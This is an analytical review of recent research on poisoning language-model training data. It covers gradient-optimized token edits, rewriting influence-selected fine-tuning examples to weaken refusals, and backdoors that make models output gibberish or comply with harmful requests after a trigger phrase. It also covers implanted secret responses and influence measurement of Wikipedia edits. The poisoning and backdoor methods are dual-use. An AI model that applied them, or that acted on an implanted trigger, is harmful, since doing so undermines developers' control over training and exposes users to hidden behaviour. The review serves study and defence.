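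Over 1,517 combinations, the attack also worked better with an alphabet of 26 letters than with one of 29, particularly when the correct and target shifts differed by an even number. Networks that learn the modular arithmetic behind these shifts often represent numbers as positions on circles of different sizes. With 26 letters, one circle can have just two positions, one for odd numbers and one for even, so shifts that differ by an even number share a position. An alphabet of 29 letters allows no such overlap because 29 is prime. Rosser and colleagues conclude that the attack mostly amplifies patterns the model has already learned. The results fit that explanation, though the researchers didn't test it by altering the representation.

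### From mixtures to real tokens

The other language experiment changed real tokens in TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million short children's stories. At each position, the attacker spreads a total weight of 1 over the vocabulary, and the model reads the weighted average embedding

$$\sum_{u} \pi_u\, e_u ,$$

where $\pi_u$ is the weight on token $u$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the objective with respect to $\pi_u$ is $e_u^\top g_i$, the same dot product that scores a swap. The mixture lets the attacker take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, before choosing the token with the largest weight.

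That final choice can undo the progress. If two tokens have embeddings −1 and 1 and the attacker's objective is highest at 0, an equal mixture of the two is exactly at 0, but either token alone is one unit away. To limit the problem, Rosser and colleagues constrained how widely the weights could spread. Their procedure changed about 19 tokens per document, or a tenth of the text.

The researchers used a model with about 8 million parameters, trained for about nine passes over the stories, and tried to make it predict one animal where a story called for another. They edited 100 documents and repeated the last 1,000 training steps. The edited documents made up 0.16% of the 64,000 documents used in those steps, but only about 0.005% of the whole collection.

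The objective improved for most of the 90 pairs of different animals, and the target animal gained more probability than the eight animals outside the pair. However, the target became more likely than the original animal at only 0.1% of the positions tested. The average improvement in the objective was 42.3, but this is the sum of the changes in log-probability over every position where the original animal appears, so the average change per position was smaller.

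A reader would also notice these edits, since the published example contains many substitutions that break the grammar. The edits in that example removed the target animal and inserted the original one, whereas an open demonstration would do the reverse. Rosser and colleagues call such edits interpretable because the words are related to the task, but it isn't obvious why these particular words should help the attacker. They suggest that this kind of poison may get past filters that look for improbable text, but they didn't test it against one. They say there is not yet good evidence that such attacks survive full pre-training or the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

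### Choosing examples by gradient and rewriting them by hand

The weak results could come from choosing the wrong documents or from changing them ineffectively. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two possibilities. It used influence scores to select fine-tuning examples, but replaced their responses with ordinary sentences, without using gradients to determine the wording.

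They worked with four open models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters, and mainly studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples from either end of the influence ranking, then rewrote the responses to encourage or discourage declining. For comparison, they also deleted the same examples or doubled their weight, and applied every change to randomly chosen examples. They retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

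Rewriting moved behaviour in the intended direction on all four models, and more than it did with random examples. Deleting or doubling examples had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way, even though a change in weight is exactly what an influence score is supposed to predict. In a second test, on whether the largest model refuses harmful requests, the scores on one benchmark were as follows, against 0.841 without any change:

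| Change to the examples | Top of influence ranking | Bottom of ranking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |

Rewriting random examples produced about half of the largest drop. On another benchmark of harmful requests, rewriting random examples worked almost as well as rewriting the best selection (0.346 against 0.334). Much of the effect therefore comes from the content of the new responses, and the advantage of choosing examples by influence varies by benchmark.

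Luo and colleagues contrast their results with Infusion, whose effects they say fade under longer training on transformers and language models. The Infusion paper tested longer training only on CIFAR-10 images, so it did not measure fading in language models, though such fading is plausible. Rewriting had more lasting effects, although some also shrank. On several models, rewriting top-ranked examples caused a large early shift that gradually decayed.

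Rewriting doesn't solve the attacker's original problem, because a defender who reads the new responses can plainly see the behaviour they train. But the study shows that an influence score can help find where to intervene even when its prediction about reweighting fails.

### Poison that needs no gradient

An attacker who accepts visible poison may not need gradients with respect to training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They varied the number of poisoned documents, each of which contained the trigger phrase followed by random tokens.

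The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 weren't enough. The larger models also trained on more clean text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

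This seems to conflict with the implicit formula, in which doubling the clean data roughly halves the effect of a poisoned point. But that rule assumes that the clean data resist the change. A small regression shows what happens when they don't. Suppose the learner fits $y = wx + cu$ with penalty $(w^2 + c^2)/2$, where the feature $u$ is zero in every clean example. The attacker adds $k$ points with $x = 0$, $u = 1$ and label $b$. Minimizing half the squared error plus the penalty gives

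$$c = \frac{k}{k+1}\, b ,$$

however many clean examples there are. One point brings $c$ halfway to $b$, and nine bring it to 90%. A rare trigger phrase plays the part of $u$, since clean text hardly ever contains it and so gives the model little reason to unlearn the association. Infusion's targets are ordinary images and common words, about which the clean data have plenty to teach.

The regression is only an analogy, because a language model uses the same parameters for many phrases. Souly and colleagues point to a different factor, which is that larger models learn from fewer examples. They also found that putting more poisoned examples in each batch raised the total number needed, which suggests that the model has to train on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps.

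The study covered only simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours, according to Anthropic, the AI company that ran it with two British institutes. In tests with a different backdoor, which made the model switch languages, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, but the researchers tested only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule.

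### Teaching a response that the training data never contain

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used gradients to implant a secret response in a model without ever showing it that response, so that the owner of a dataset could later check whether someone had trained a model on it. A secret inserted openly would be easy to filter out of the model's output.

Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues developed for images, was later adapted to text. The target is the gradient that would teach a trained surrogate model to give a secret response to a secret prompt.

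As in the TinyStories experiment, the search runs over mixtures of tokens. It adds random noise to the mixture weights at each step, so that the mixtures behave like random draws from the vocabulary but remain differentiable. Sampling tokens from the final mixture weights produces real text.

Bouaziz and colleagues then trained new models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, using different starting weights, which is a harder test than repeating the end of an existing run. They counted a success for each token of the secret response that appeared among the model's 20 most likely predictions. A model that had never seen the poison would have a 20 in 49,136 chance, or about 0.04%, of succeeding on each token.

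When poison made up 0.003% of the training tokens, the result for a model with 360 million parameters had a probability of about $10^{-14}$ of occurring by chance. For the largest model and longer responses, the probability was about $10^{-55}$. These numbers are good evidence that the poison affected the model, but they make the effect look stronger than it was. Four secret responses of one token each give a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ if all are among the model's top 20 predictions, even if none is its first choice. Ordinary benchmark scores didn't change noticeably.

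The secret prompts were random token sequences, so clean text contained almost no information about them. This makes the task more like implanting a rare trigger than changing which animal a model expects in a story, and may help explain why the effect survived training from scratch. Inserting the secret directly still worked best.

Poison made on a larger surrogate worked better. Against victims with 135 million parameters, the probability of the result under chance was about $8 \times 10^{-4}$ for poison made on a model of the same size and about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ for poison made on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. All the models shared a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test whether poison transfers to a different one. An off-the-shelf text-quality classifier put every poisoned document in its lowest category, so a developer who filtered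 the data would probably have removed them.

### Measuring edits that people wrote

Researchers can also apply these gradients to text that nobody optimized. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 Wikipedia edits in which volunteers added sourced material about animal welfare. They fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on 118 passages from those edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They used MAGIC, the exact method described in the previous section, to estimate how removing each passage would change the model's loss on two sets of questions.

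For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the edits in each of five runs with different training orders. For other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten did, about as many as expected by chance. Fine-tuning a separate model only on the edits also lowered its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 11.9 to 8.4 on text about animal welfare. This text was held out according to the abstract, but according to the methods section, the model was tested on the same two collections used for training, so some of the improvement may be memorization.

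These results show that passages about a topic affect a model's predictions on that topic when they make up half of a small fine-tuning set. The random passages were mostly about other subjects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of these edits from that of any other writing about animal welfare. Brazilek and colleagues, who disclose ties to animal-welfare research organizations, also argue that the edits have already changed the largest commercial models. They didn't measure this or test any chatbot's responses in conversation.
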